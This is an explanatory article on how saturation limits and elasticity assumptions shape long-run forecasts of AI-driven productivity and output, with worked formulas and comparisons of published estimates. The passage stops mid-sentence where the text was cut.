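# Ceilings on productivity gains and market size in long-run forecasts of automation

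## What a ceiling is and where it enters a forecast of automation

Economists who forecast the effects of automation usually start from tasks, such as reviewing a contract or welding a seam. They estimate how many tasks machines can do, how widely people use the machines, how much each use saves, and how much more people buy when the price falls. From these estimates they calculate a change in national output or employment. Any of these estimated quantities can level off. A ceiling, or saturation limit, is a level that a quantity approaches but does not pass, however much the factor driving it increases. Including a ceiling often makes little difference to a forecast over a few years, but it can determine the result over several decades.

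*Seven centuries of energy services* (2006), a history of lighting in the United Kingdom, compares the year 2000 with 1800. The cost of lighting fell to less than one three-thousandth of its starting value, and the average person came to use 6,500 times as much light. GDP per head rose only 15-fold, and cheaper light was just one of many causes of that growth.

Part of the gap is measurement error. Nordhaus (1994), in *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, found that traditional price indexes had overstated the growth in the price of light since the early nineteenth century by a factor of between 900 and 1,600, so official output figures miss most of the gain. But correcting the index raises measured growth only in proportion to light's share of spending, which shrank. People used 6,500 times as much light per head at under a three-thousandth of the price, so spending on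 light per head roughly doubled at most, while incomes rose 15-fold. Light's share of income therefore fell to about a seventh of its earlier level, or less, and each further price cut applied to a smaller part of the economy.

Computing has followed a similar path. In a lecture, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the economist Charles Jones points out that a phone now holds 100 million times more transistors than the machines of the early 1970s, but people have not become more productive by the same factor. He also considers an infinite supply of software, which would make the US about 2 percent richer because software makes up about 2 percent of its GDP.

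### From tasks to output

Most forecasts of output multiply a handful of terms. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a compact version:

rise in productivity ≈ affected share × diffusion share × log gain × cost share of labour

The affected share is the fraction of the economy's tasks that a technology can do or improve; Korinek and colleagues weight each task by its share of the wage bill. The diffusion share is the fraction of that work on which people actually use the technology. In their example, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, people use it on 40 percent of the work in those tasks, each use brings a log gain of 0.45, and labour accounts for 60 percent of total spending. The product is 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 × 0.6 = 0.032, a productivity rise of about 3 percent.

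Productivity here means total factor productivity (TFP), which is output relative to all inputs combined. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes TFP and one other main measure, labour productivity, which is output per hour of work. Suppose a bakery increases its equipment by 25 percent and goes from 100 loaves an hour to 120 with the same staff. Its labour productivity rises 20 percent. If labour makes up 60 percent of its costs and equipment 40 percent (ignoring the flour), its combined inputs rise about 9 percent and its TFP only about 10 percent. National output can rise by more than TFP when automation leads firms to add capital, as the bakery did.

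The cost share, s, is the fraction of total spending that goes to a task, product or input. Multiplying the percentage saved on an item by its cost share gives the percentage saved overall, so a 10 percent saving on an item with a cost share of 2 percent reduces total spending by 0.2 percent.

The log gain, written a, is the natural logarithm of the factor by which a task's unit cost falls. Economists like it because successive gains add up, so two halvings of cost give twice the log gain of one. It differs greatly from a percentage saving when the changes are large.

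| Unit cost falls to | Percentage saving | Log gain (a) |
|---|---|---|
| nine-tenths | 10% | 0.11 |
| 64 percent (the worked example) | 36% | 0.45 |
| a half | 50% | 0.69 |
| a twentieth | 95% | 3.0 |
| a thousandth | 99.9% | 6.9 |

For small changes the two measures nearly agree, but the percentage saving can never pass 100, while the log gain has no maximum. Cutting the cost from a twentieth of its old level to a thousandth adds about five points to the percentage saving and more than doubles the log gain. A forecaster who multiplies the cost share by a log gain sets no ceiling, but one who multiplies it by a percentage saving does, perhaps without noticing. The infinite software example works roughly the second way, since the most anyone can save is the whole 2 percent.

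The affected share and the diffusion share cannot exceed 100 percent, and either may level off well below that. Korinek and colleagues model both with logistic curves, S-shaped paths that start like exponential growth and then level off, and give each its own ceiling. They let the log gain rise linearly, without a ceiling. A forecast published by ProMarket sets a separate limit for each sector, so diffusion slows as a sector nears its "automation ceiling". The log gain has no logical maximum, but it may well have a practical one, since a machine still uses electricity and somebody may still have to check its work.

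The cost share creates a less obvious ceiling because it changes when prices do. How much it changes depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ), which measures how readily buyers or producers shift between tasks or inputs as relative prices change. At σ = 0.5, a task that becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others gains only about 5 percent in relative quantity, so its share of spending falls. If the unit cost of a task with a 10 percent cost share halves, its share drops to about 7 percent when σ is 0.5, stays at 10 percent when σ is 1, and rises to about 18 percent when σ is 2. If the unit cost instead falls a thousandfold with σ at 0.5, the share drops to about a third of one percent, and further savings on the task hardly reduce total cost.

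The multiplication above holds the cost share at its starting value, which is a fair approximation for small changes but gets worse as they grow. Korinek and colleagues set σ at 0.5, while noting that published estimates run from below one to above one. Their exact solution to the worked example is 0.029, compared with 0.032 from the multiplication. In the exact solution, unlike the multiplication, the gain in output levels off when σ is below one, even if the log gain rises forever. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, call the tasks responsible "weak links" because they limit total output when other tasks cannot replace them.

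### From price to employment

Forecasts for a single product or industry use the same fall in unit cost to project revenue and employment. When firms need less labour per unit, competition lowers the price and people buy more. Revenue is price times quantity, and employment is quantity times labour per unit.

In *Automation and jobs when technology boosts employment*, the economist James Bessen applies this reasoning to the US cotton textile, steel and car industries. In each, employment grew alongside automation for a long time and then fell, although labour productivity rose at a roughly steady rate throughout. The reversal came from a change in the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Early in the nineteenth century a typical adult owned one set of clothes, and cheaper cloth met a large unmet demand. By the middle of the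 twentieth century most people had full closets, so there was less unmet demand for cheaper cloth to meet.

Light has gone through the same change. According to research quoted by Our World in Data, a 10 percent fall in the price of light in the later nineteenth century brought 17 percent more use, an elasticity of 1.7. Spending on light therefore rose by about 5 percent (0.90 × 1.17 ≈ 1.05). Through the twentieth century the elasticity was between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, the same price cut brings 6 percent more use, and spending falls by about 5 percent (0.90 × 1.06 ≈ 0.95). If labour per unit also falls by 10 percent, employment rises by about 5 percent in the first case and falls by about 5 percent in the second.

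In this chain, a ceiling most naturally applies to quantity, because a person wants only so much cloth or light. The price may also have a floor, set by the cost of materials and energy. If people stop buying more while labour per unit keeps falling, revenue and employment shrink rather than level off. Employment starts to fall even earlier, once the elasticity drops below one, when quantity may still have a long way to rise.

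The cost share, which is an industry's revenue divided by total spending, connects the two chains. A forecaster who expects demand for a product to saturate while its price keeps falling should also expect its cost share to decline, and should not use today's share in a calculation for 2060.

### Kinds of ceiling

People say that something "levels off" both when it hits a maximum and when it merely slows down. The affected share has a true maximum, since no technology can do more than 100 percent of tasks. Diminishing returns are different. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, discusses a common growth equation in which the speed of improvement is proportional to the level already reached, A, raised to some power r. With r at one half, returns diminish: A must quadruple for the speed to double. Yet A still grows with the square of time, and eventually passes any level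 one cares to name. To get a real plateau the equation needs another term. The logistic equation has one:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

Here k is the initial growth rate and K is the ceiling. The second term is tiny while A is small and cancels the first when A reaches K. An elasticity of 0.6 for light is a diminishing response, not a ceiling, because if the elasticity stayed at 0.6, consumption would keep rising as long as the price kept falling.

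A ceiling can also apply to the level of output or to its growth rate, and neither implies the other. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through electrification, engines, antibiotics and the internet. Even if 2 percent were a hard cap on growth, which nobody has shown, the level could still rise nearly twentyfold over 150 years. If automation can instead raise output by at most 20 percent, the full gain adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth when spread over ten years and about 9.5 when spread over two. In both cases the extra growth then stops. A forecast of rapid growth over a short period is therefore compatible with a low ceiling on the level of output.

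The difference matters more in research, because new ideas build on old ones. Korinek and colleagues build their model so that a one-time increase in research effort raises the long-run stock of ideas but not its long-run growth rate. Ord considers the other kind of limit. If AI systems design their own successors, each round takes some minimum time, which Ord calls the generation time. As long as that time cannot shrink towards zero, capability cannot become infinite by a finite date, but the argument does not cap how high it eventually climbs.

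Some ceilings change over time. *Carrying capacity* (Meyer and Ausubel, 1999) extended the logistic model so that the limit itself rises along an S-curve as people invent technologies that raise it. For the populations of both England and Japan, a model with two pulses of growth and one change of limit between them appeared to fit. An observer near the end of the first pulse could have estimated the ceiling at that time quite accurately and still been badly wrong about population over the following century.

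Forecasts of automation run the same risk. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects only cognitive tasks and leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why their scenarios stop at 2030. The restriction is reasonable over four years, but extending it to 2060 would mean assuming that machines never take over more physical work, and would probably set the ceiling too low. *Seven centuries of energy services* warns against relying too heavily on past trends in long-run forecasts of energy use, for two reasons that have opposite effects: demand may saturate, and new technologies and fuels may arrive.

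### Why short-run data rarely reveal the formula

Ord explains why data often can't show whether a process has a ceiling. An exponential can describe the start of a process very well even when the true equation contains a limiting term, because that term begins very small.

Three hypothetical quantities start at 1 and grow at the same initial rate. The first has no ceiling, the second has a ceiling of 10,000, and the third has a ceiling of 1,000. When the first reaches 10, the second is at 9.99 and the third is at 9.91. Few economic series are measured accurately enough to distinguish them at this point, yet the second will eventually be ten times as large as the third, and the first will keep growing without limit.

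A recent dispute over AI capabilities is a real example of this problem. The evaluation group METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with 50% success. It reported that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that an exponential fitted very closely. METR also fitted an S-curve, whose midpoint was far in the future. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models and put the midpoint in June 2025, which has already passed. Part of the disagreement probably comes from how the curves were fitted. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of task length, which treats a doubling from two seconds to four like a doubling from one hour to two. Ge and colleagues fitted their curve to the lengths themselves, so the few most recent models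 largely determine the curve.

Ge and colleagues' data end in November 2025, so they cannot show where AI capability stands now. The researchers consider both the plateau and continued exponential growth plausible, and write that data alone cannot rule out either. They also show how growth in overall capability can hide separate ceilings. If overall capability is the product of several components, each following its own S-curve and starting later than the last, the total can keep growing fast after the early components have flattened. It levels off only after the last one does.

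## How large a projected change must be before a ceiling matters

Forecasters can rarely detect a ceiling in early data, so they often have to decide whether to include one before they can estimate where it lies. In many forecasts the decision makes almost no difference. How much it matters depends on the size of the projected change compared with the room left below the ceiling. Fairly simple algebra gives the size of the error in two common cases, a quantity that grows over time and an economy in which some tasks become cheaper.

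### Exponential growth with and without a ceiling

Suppose a quantity starts at N₀ and would grow at rate r if nothing limited it. An exponential forecast for time t is then N₀e^(rt). If the quantity really follows a logistic curve with ceiling K, solving the logistic equation gives

actual level = N₀e^(rt) / [1 + N₀(e^(rt) − 1)/K]

The numerator is the exponential forecast, so the denominator is the factor by which that forecast overshoots:

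overshoot factor = 1 + N₀(e^(rt) − 1)/K

The term N₀(e^(rt) − 1) is the projected rise. If that rise equals 5 percent of the ceiling, the forecast is 5 percent too high, and if it equals the whole ceiling, the forecast is twice the actual level.

If a quantity starts at 1 percent of its ceiling and grows logistically, an exponential projection of a tenfold rise will be 9 percent too high, which few people would notice. A projected hundredfold rise will be about 2 times the actual value, and a thousandfold rise about 11 times. If the quantity initially doubles every year, the projection reaches these points after roughly 3, 7 and 10 years, so a forecast that ignores the ceiling looks right for the first three years but is far too high by the tenth. The error also depends on how close the quantity starts to its ceiling. If it starts at a millionth of the ceiling, a projected thousandfold rise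 is only 0.1 percent too high.

The scenarios in Korinek and colleagues' work show how quickly a ceiling can matter. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI affected 14 percent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026, and they set the ceiling at 62.4 percent, the share of US workers in cognitive occupations. The last column below shows the results with the same growth rates but no ceiling.

| Scenario | Affected share in 2030, with the ceiling | At the same rate r, without it |
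|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 23% |
| Substantial | 30% | 45% |
| Extreme | 50% | 195% |

The ceiling hardly matters in the modest scenario. Without it, the extreme scenario would have AI affecting almost twice as many tasks as exist after only three and a half years. Forecasters would notice that error because a share has an obvious maximum. Revenue and computing power have no obvious maximum, so an equally large error in a forecast of either could easily go unnoticed.

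The formula also gives the cost of setting a ceiling too low. Suppose the true ceiling is ten times the assumed one, and the quantity starts at 1 percent of the assumed one. When the exponential projection shows a tenfold rise, the forecast with the wrong ceiling is about 7 percent too low. When it shows a thousandfold rise, the actual level is 5.5 times the forecast. A badly chosen ceiling is therefore about as harmless as a missing one over short distances, and can do comparable damage over long ones. (These percentages are specific to the logistic curve. Other S-curves bend earlier or later.)

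### Hulten's theorem and two forecasts that use it

National output needs a different calculation because it combines many tasks, and only some of them become cheaper. The usual starting point is a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978, which justifies multiplying shares by savings, as most forecasts of automation do. In an efficient economy, if one producer becomes slightly more productive, economy-wide TFP rises by that producer's percentage gain times its sales as a share of GDP. For a task, the gain is multiplied by the task's share of costs instead. *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks* (2025) gives an example of a productivity loss: if a technology accounts for a fifth of all spending and becomes 10 percent less productive, output falls by 2 percent.

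Applying the theorem doesn't require knowing how easily buyers can switch to something else, or who supplies whom. In an efficient economy, firms already use each worker and machine where it is worth most, so shifting a few of them elsewhere gains almost nothing. The gain therefore comes almost entirely from the direct saving, whose value depends on how much people were spending on the item. This reasoning holds only for small changes.

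Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, applied the theorem to AI. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates the aggregate gain from the fraction of tasks that AI affects and the average saving on each. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other numbers into the same formula and got a result ten times as large. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* sets the inputs side by side:

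| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks that AI could affect | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Share of those tasks on which AI pays for itself | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Average saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

(Aghion and Bunel attribute their 57 percent to the 2024 version of Acemoglu's paper, and with that figure his result rounds to 0.7 percent.)

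The largest difference is in the first row. Eloundou and colleagues got the lower figure by asking which tasks a language model could speed up substantially. Pizzinelli and colleagues got the higher one, about 60 percent for the United States, by looking at the abilities that occupations require.

The estimate in the second row depends on an unstated ceiling. Svanberg and colleagues found that, at current costs, adopting computer vision would pay in only 23 percent of the tasks it could do. Aghion and Bunel point out that using this figure in a ten-year forecast assumes AI gets no cheaper over that period. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, the share rises to about 50 percent within the decade, and if costs halve every year, it reaches about 80 percent. The 23 percent figure was therefore a reasonable estimate of the limit at one date, but the limit rises as costs fall.

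For the third row, Acemoglu averaged the results of two studies of workers using AI, one of customer service staff and one of professionals doing writing tasks. Aghion and Bunel added a third study, in which programmers gained 56 percent, which raised the average from 27 to 40 percent. Using the lowest and highest plausible values for every input, they estimate between 0.07 and 1.24 percentage points of extra TFP growth a year.

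They also estimated the gain without the formula, by comparing AI with earlier technologies. If AI raises productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, it would add 1.3 percentage points a year to growth. If it matches the American computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s, it would add 0.8. By either method, they expect the extra growth from cheaper production to stop once the whole economy has adopted AI, which amounts to a ceiling on the level of output. They add that AI could raise growth permanently if it also speeds up the production of new ideas.

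An estimate by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, shows how much a single input can change a result. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half*, the company first estimated that widespread AI use could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth. It cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points after allowing for tasks that Claude attempted and failed. The underlying conversations date from November 2025 (Anthropic 2026), and newer models fail less often, so the size of that cut is probably out of date.

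### The exact gain when costs fall a long way

Hulten's theorem approximates the effect of a small change in cost. Estimating the effect of a large fall also requires an assumption about how buyers respond as relative prices change. The usual choice is a CES function, a production formula in which the elasticity of substitution, σ, stays constant.

Choose units so that every task costs 1 at the start. In a CES economy the cost of producing one unit of output is then

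unit cost of output = [sum of (initial cost share × task cost^(1−σ))]^(1/(1−σ))

Now let the tasks that AI performs, with a combined cost share of s, become cheaper by a log gain of a. Each costs e^(−a) instead of 1. The other tasks still cost 1, as long as wages and the price of capital stay the same. Putting these two groups into the sum gives

unit cost of output = [1 − s + s·e^(−(1−σ)a)]^(1/(1−σ))

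If a unit of output costs half as much, the same inputs produce twice as much, so the gain is one divided by this cost:

output gain = [1 − s + s·e^(−(1−σ)a)]^(−1/(1−σ))

The formula divides by zero at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 the gain approaches e^(sa). This is the log-linear rule, which is Hulten's theorem applied as though the cost share never changed.

The extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues provides realistic numbers. AI affects 50 percent of tasks, people use it for 60 percent of the work in those tasks, and labour accounts for 60 percent of costs, so s = 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.18. The log gain is 0.8, so unit cost falls by a factor of 2.2. In the table, s stays at 0.18 and σ at 0.5 while the cost falls further. The table also includes two other shortcuts that forecasters use. Only the second row corresponds to a published scenario, and all the gains come directly from the formulas.

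| Fall in unit cost | Exact CES gain | Log-linear rule, e^(sa) | Share × percentage saving | Share × percentage rise in productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 1.019 | 1.019 | 1.018 | 1.020 |
| 2.2-fold (a = 0.8) | 1.13 | 1.15 | 1.10 | 1.22 |
| 20-fold | 1.35 | 1.71 | 1.17 | 4.42 |
| 1,000-fold | 1.47 | 3.47 | 1.18 | 181 |
| without limit | 1.49 | no limit | 1.18 | no limit |

For a 10 percent fall in cost, all four methods give nearly the same answer. For a 20-fold fall, their estimates range from a one-sixth rise in output to more than a quadrupling. The exact gain levels off at 1.49 because the other 82 percent of the economy, measured by initial cost, has not become cheaper.

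As a check, MIT Stone Center multiplies the four inputs of the extreme scenario and gets a TFP gain of 14.4 percent. The full model, in which wages and the price of capital also change, gives 13.4 percent, and the formula above gives 13.0. So even when GDP grows by 15 percent a year, this ceiling lowers the TFP gain by 2030 by only about a percentage point. The log gain of 0.8 is equivalent to a 55 percent saving in cost or a 123 percent rise in productivity, and a forecaster can put any of the three numbers into the multiplication.

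### Why the choice of units can reverse the error

The table shows that whether a linear rule exaggerates a large gain depends on the units. A percentage saving cannot exceed 100 percent, as noted earlier, so here the linear rule projects a rise in output of at most 18 percent. The exact gain is 35 percent for a 20-fold fall in cost and approaches 49 percent as the cost nears zero, so the linear rule is too low in this case.

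If the gain is entered as a percentage rise in productivity, the error is in the opposite direction and grows much faster. Cutting the time a task takes to a thousandth raises productivity on that task by 99,900 percent, and 18 percent of that is about 18,000 percent.

Each shortcut is exact for one value of σ. Multiplying the cost share by the percentage saving gives the exact fall in total cost if σ is 0, when people use tasks in fixed proportions. The log-linear rule is exact if σ is 1. Multiplying the cost share by the percentage rise in productivity is exact if σ is 2, when buyers shift heavily towards whatever has become cheaper. A forecaster who picks a unit for convenience is therefore assuming a value of σ, and for large changes that assumption largely determines the answer.

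Some published forecasts mix units. Aghion and Bunel average figures they describe as productivity gains, then enter the result, 40 percent, as a saving in labour cost. If a worker produces 40 percent more per hour, the time per unit falls by only 29 percent. At σ = 0.5, the exact formula then gives a gain of 5.5 percent over ten years, compared with 8.2 percent if the 40 percent really is a saving. Their published 6.8 percent lies between the two, so the ambiguity is tolerable at this scale.

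*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects a change large enough for the ceiling to matter. In this experimental study of consultants, data analysts and managers working with AI models of different strength, each year of progress in the models cut the time to complete a task by 8 percent. The study extrapolates to an average productivity boost of 175.1 percent over the coming decade, then multiplies it by the 19.9 percent of tasks that AI can automate and a 57 percent labour share to get a gain of about 20 percent. If a boost of 175 percent means 2.75 times as much work per hour, the exact formula at σ = 0.5 gives a gain of 9.7 percent, less than half as much. The gap between the two calculations widens with every further year of extrapolation.

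The value σ = 0.5 is an assumption and may be wrong. With σ at 0.9, a 20-fold fall in cost raises output by 61 percent, compared with 35 percent at 0.5 and 71 percent under the log-linear rule. If σ exceeds one, as in some published estimates, the log-linear rule underestimates the gain and this kind of ceiling doesn't exist. A forecaster who adopts 0.5 without testing alternatives may impose a ceiling that is far too low.

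### A correction for medium-sized changes

The exact formula treats every task outside AI's reach alike, but real economies are more complicated. In *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, Baqaee and Farhi (2017) work out how far Hulten's theorem goes wrong in general. They start from an odd prediction. Walmart and US electricity production each have sales of around 4 percent of GDP, so according to the theorem a given loss of productivity at either would do equal damage. That may be true for a tiny loss, but few people would expect the same effects if either lost half its capacity.

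Their correction rests on one observation. The first-order effect of a productivity change is the producer's sales share, so the second-order effect is how fast that share moves as productivity changes. For the simple CES economy above, this gives

log of output gain ≈ sa − ½(1−σ)·s(1−s)·a²

Hulten's theorem, a log-linear rule, overstates the aggregate gain by a fraction of roughly ½(1−σ)(1−s)a, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, s is the automated task's cost share, and a is its log productivity gain. With σ at 0.5 and a small cost share, the error is about 0.25a. If the task's cost falls by a third, a is about 0.4 and the error is about a tenth. If the cost halves, the error is about a sixth.

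The size of s barely affects this fraction, so a forecast with a small total can still have a large proportional error. With Aghion and Bunel's inputs, the correction is about half a percentage point over ten years if the 40 percent is a log gain, which is far too little to explain their tenfold gap with Acemoglu. They disagree with him about how much work AI will do and how well, and a better formula would not settle that.

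The correction fails for very large changes because it contains a² and so eventually outweighs the first term. With s = 0.18 and σ = 0.5, it gives an output gain of 1.23 for a 20-fold fall in cost, compared with the exact 1.35. For a thousandfold fall it gives 0.60, which would mean that progress in some tasks makes the economy 40 percent smaller. The correction is useful for finding out whether a ceiling matters, but when one does, the forecaster needs the exact formula.

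Baqaee and Farhi also show that the speed of the change matters, because workers take time to move. In the calculations above, workers can leave tasks that need fewer people and help with the rest. If they cannot move at all and σ is 0.5, the correction is twice as large, and a 20-fold productivity gain in 18 percent of the economy raises output by 21 percent rather than 35 percent. Rapid automation could at first raise output by less than forecast, even if the long-run estimate is right.

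Baqaee and Farhi test the size of the correction on two historical cases. In the first, spending on crude oil rose quickly, from 1.8 percent of world GDP in 1972 to 7.6 percent in 1979, as producers restricted supply and the price soared. Baqaee and Farhi estimate that by 1980 oil production had fallen 13 percent relative to its trend. The simple rule uses the 1972 share, so it puts the loss of world output at 1.8 percent of 13 percent, or 0.23 percent. For past data, the correction uses the average of the shares before and after, which raises the estimated loss to 0.61 percent. When σ is below one, the simple rule understates the harm from having less of a good and overstates the benefit from having more.

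The second case is closer to automation. Between 1948 and 2014, TFP in the United States grew by 68 percent. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that it would have grown by 87 percent if each industry had kept its 1948 share of sales while its productivity grew as it actually did. The simple rule therefore overstates growth by more than a quarter, because the industries that improved fastest came to account for a smaller part of the economy, a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Averaging the 1948 and 2014 shares removes most of the error.

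This is good evidence that shares move enough to matter, although it doesn't isolate σ. Part of the gap arises because people spend more on services such as health care as they become richer, whatever happens to relative prices. The result also doesn't necessarily apply to single companies. Baqaee and Farhi note that industries tend to complement each other, while firms within an industry tend to be substitutes. If one law firm automates its work and its rivals do not, it can take their customers and increase its share of spending, but if the whole profession automates, the profession's share may well fall.

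### Comparing the projected change with the distance to the ceiling

Both derivations lead to the same test, which divides the change projected without a ceiling by the distance from the starting point to the nearest plausible ceiling. For a quantity on a logistic curve that starts far below its ceiling, the proportional overshoot is about equal to this ratio. For output in a CES economy, where both the change and the distance should be in logs, the overshoot is about half the ratio. A forecaster can leave the ceiling out if the ratio is under a tenth. If the ratio is above one, the forecast has passed the ceiling, and any result depends mainly on the forecaster's assumptions about the ceiling.

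The maximum log gain in output is −ln(1 − s)/(1 − σ), where s is the cost share of the affected tasks and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.5, the log gain projected by the log-linear rule is about 13 percent of this maximum in Acemoglu's forecast and about 18 percent in Aghion and Bunel's, so accounting for the ceiling would change either forecast by less than a tenth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the projected gain is 36 percent of the maximum, and the rule overstates the log gain by 18 percent. If costs fell 20-fold across the same tasks, the rule would project a log gain 1.36 times the maximum.

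When a forecast multiplies several quantities, each one needs its own test. In the same extreme scenario, the share of tasks affected would rise by 181 percentage points without a ceiling, but the model leaves room for only 48, a ratio of 3.7. The limit on how many tasks AI can affect therefore matters much sooner than the limit from tasks that stay expensive.

The test requires a rough estimate of the ceiling, and often the best a forecaster can do is try a low value and a high one. For the affected share, the low value could be the 62.4 percent that Korinek and colleagues use, and the high value could be 100 percent, in case machines also take over physical work. Moving from the low ceiling to the high one raises the affected share in 2030 from 20 to 21 percent at the modest scenario's growth rate, and from 50 to 69 percent at the extreme scenario's.

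## How far output can rise while some tasks stay slow

How far output can rise depends on how much of the work stays slow and how easily people can do without the slow part. Researchers have measured this most directly within single tasks, where the arithmetic is also simplest.

### Amdahl's law inside one task

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share between them. Engineers now call the rule Amdahl's law, and it applies to any job with a fast part and a slow part. If a share s of the time goes to work that a machine can speed up, and the machine does that work k times as fast, then

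overall speed-up = 1/((1 − s) + s/k)

The denominator is the new time as a fraction of the old. As k grows, s/k shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − s).

Suppose a lawyer takes ten hours to review a set of contracts. An AI system can take over eight of those hours, but the lawyer has to check its output, which takes two hours however fast the system works. So s, the share of the original time that AI can take over, is 0.8, and the other fifth is fixed.

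| Speed of AI on its part | Total time | Speed-up | Log gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.8 hours | 3.6 | 1.27 |
| 100 times | 2.08 hours | 4.8 | 1.57 |
| 1,000 times | 2.008 hours | 4.98 | 1.61 |
| without limit | 2 hours | 5 | 1.61 |

Increasing the AI system's speedup from 10 times to 100 times saves 43 minutes, and increasing it to 1,000 times saves another four. Faster checking would help much more. If the check took one hour, an AI system only 10 times as fast would bring the total down to 1.8 hours, less than an infinitely fast system would take with a two-hour check.

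The same arithmetic applies to a whole production process. In a 2026 blog post on AI coding tools, Dubach puts writing code at 25 to 35 percent of the work of producing software. Doubling the speed of that part would let a team produce 14 to 21 percent more, and cutting its time to zero would allow 33 to 54 percent more. (Dubach gives 15 to 25 percent for a "100% coding speedup", which fits a doubling better than it fits code that takes no time at all.)

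### Measured gains per task

Korinek and colleagues start their scenarios from log gains of 0.30 to 0.45, which mean that a task takes 26 to 36 percent less time. They base this range on field trials and on firms at the forefront of AI use. Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) reports a time saving of about 80 percent, a log gain of 1.6, which is roughly four times the gain in the trials. This figure is implied by Claude's own estimates. Researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional alone and how long it took with AI. The average task would have taken about 90 minutes without AI.

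Part of the gap probably comes from time that the conversations don't show. An 80 percent saving cuts a 90-minute task to 18 minutes. If the user then spends another 40 minutes checking and finishing the work elsewhere, the total is 58 minutes and the log gain is 0.44, within the range from the trials. Anthropic acknowledges that its method leaves this time out. People also presumably bring Claude the jobs it is good at, and the trials mostly used earlier models.

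It is also unclear how well Claude estimates times. On 1,000 software jobs with recorded completion times, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the actual times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. That is respectable, given that Claude saw only a title and a short description of each job. But the test didn't cover how long people spend on a job with AI, which is also needed to calculate the time saved.

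Time savings also vary widely by task. Anthropic estimates about 95 percent for compiling information from reports but only 20 percent for checking diagnostic images, which experts already do quickly.

In a trial from early 2025, developers took 19 percent longer when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent (METR 2026). According to Dubach, they believed they had been 20 percent faster, which is a reason to distrust surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them. By early 2026 METR thought it likely that AI was helping developers more than it had a year earlier, but considered its new data very weak evidence of how much. It had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected the selection of developers and tasks. It also could not reliably measure how long each task took developers who ran several AI agents at once.

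AI tools have also increased coding activity much more than finished software releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. The number of commits (saved sets of changes) rose by 40 percent with autocomplete, by 140 percent when developers also had interactive agents, and by 180 percent when they had autonomous agents as well. Quartz (2026) reports from the same study that developers using conversational assistants wrote 741 percent more lines of code, submitted 65 percent more code for review and finished 20 percent more releases.

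| What researchers measured | Change with AI | Log gain |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 741% more | 2.1 |
| Time per task, estimated from Claude conversations | 80% less | 1.6 |
| Code submitted for review | 65% more | 0.50 |
| Time per task, in field trials and leading firms | 26% to 36% less | 0.30 to 0.45 |
| Finished software releases | 20% more | 0.18 |
| Time per task, in METR's trial of early 2025 | 19% more | −0.17 |

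The rows aren't strictly comparable, since some measure output and others measure time, but the gain tends to be smaller when the measure covers more of the job. A forecaster who enters 1.6 as the log gain for whole tasks assumes that checking, reviewing and releasing speed up as much as drafting. Newer models are better than the ones in all these studies, so today's gains are probably larger, but the slow steps around the model may not have sped up as much.

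### When no human step remains

Amdahl's law limits the total speed-up only while somebody still has to do the slow part. Once s, the share of the work that is sped up, reaches 1, the total speed-up equals k, the factor by which that share is sped up. Korinek and colleagues distinguish augmentation, in which a worker does the task with help from AI, from automation, in which an AI system does the task itself.

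Human checking can greatly limit how far the cost of a task falls. Anthropic puts the labour cost of the average task in its sample at $55. If computing costs 50 cents and a person still spends a fifth of the original time on checking, the task costs $11.50, a 4.8-fold reduction. If nobody checks, the cost falls 110-fold, and the remaining limits are the price of computing and the cost of any mistakes.

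Korinek and colleagues cite an analysis of Claude usage in which about half of the use on the Claude website looks like automation, meaning that the user delegates the work to the model. The figure is about three quarters for use through Anthropic's API. Users may still read the results of tasks they delegate, so the share with no human step is probably smaller.

Even when a task is fully automated, people usually still have related work to do. Computers have inverted matrices without help for decades, but Jones points out that people still decide which matrix to invert. He recalls the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton saying in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of their job. Jones expects the opposite for Uber drivers, because a machine can do their whole job.

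### Infinite productivity in part of the economy

Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks while everything else stayed the same. In a CES production function, each group of tasks contributes its quantity raised to the power (σ − 1)/σ. When σ is below one, that power is negative, so an infinite quantity contributes zero and the remaining tasks alone determine output. If the automated tasks had a cost share of s, output is multiplied by

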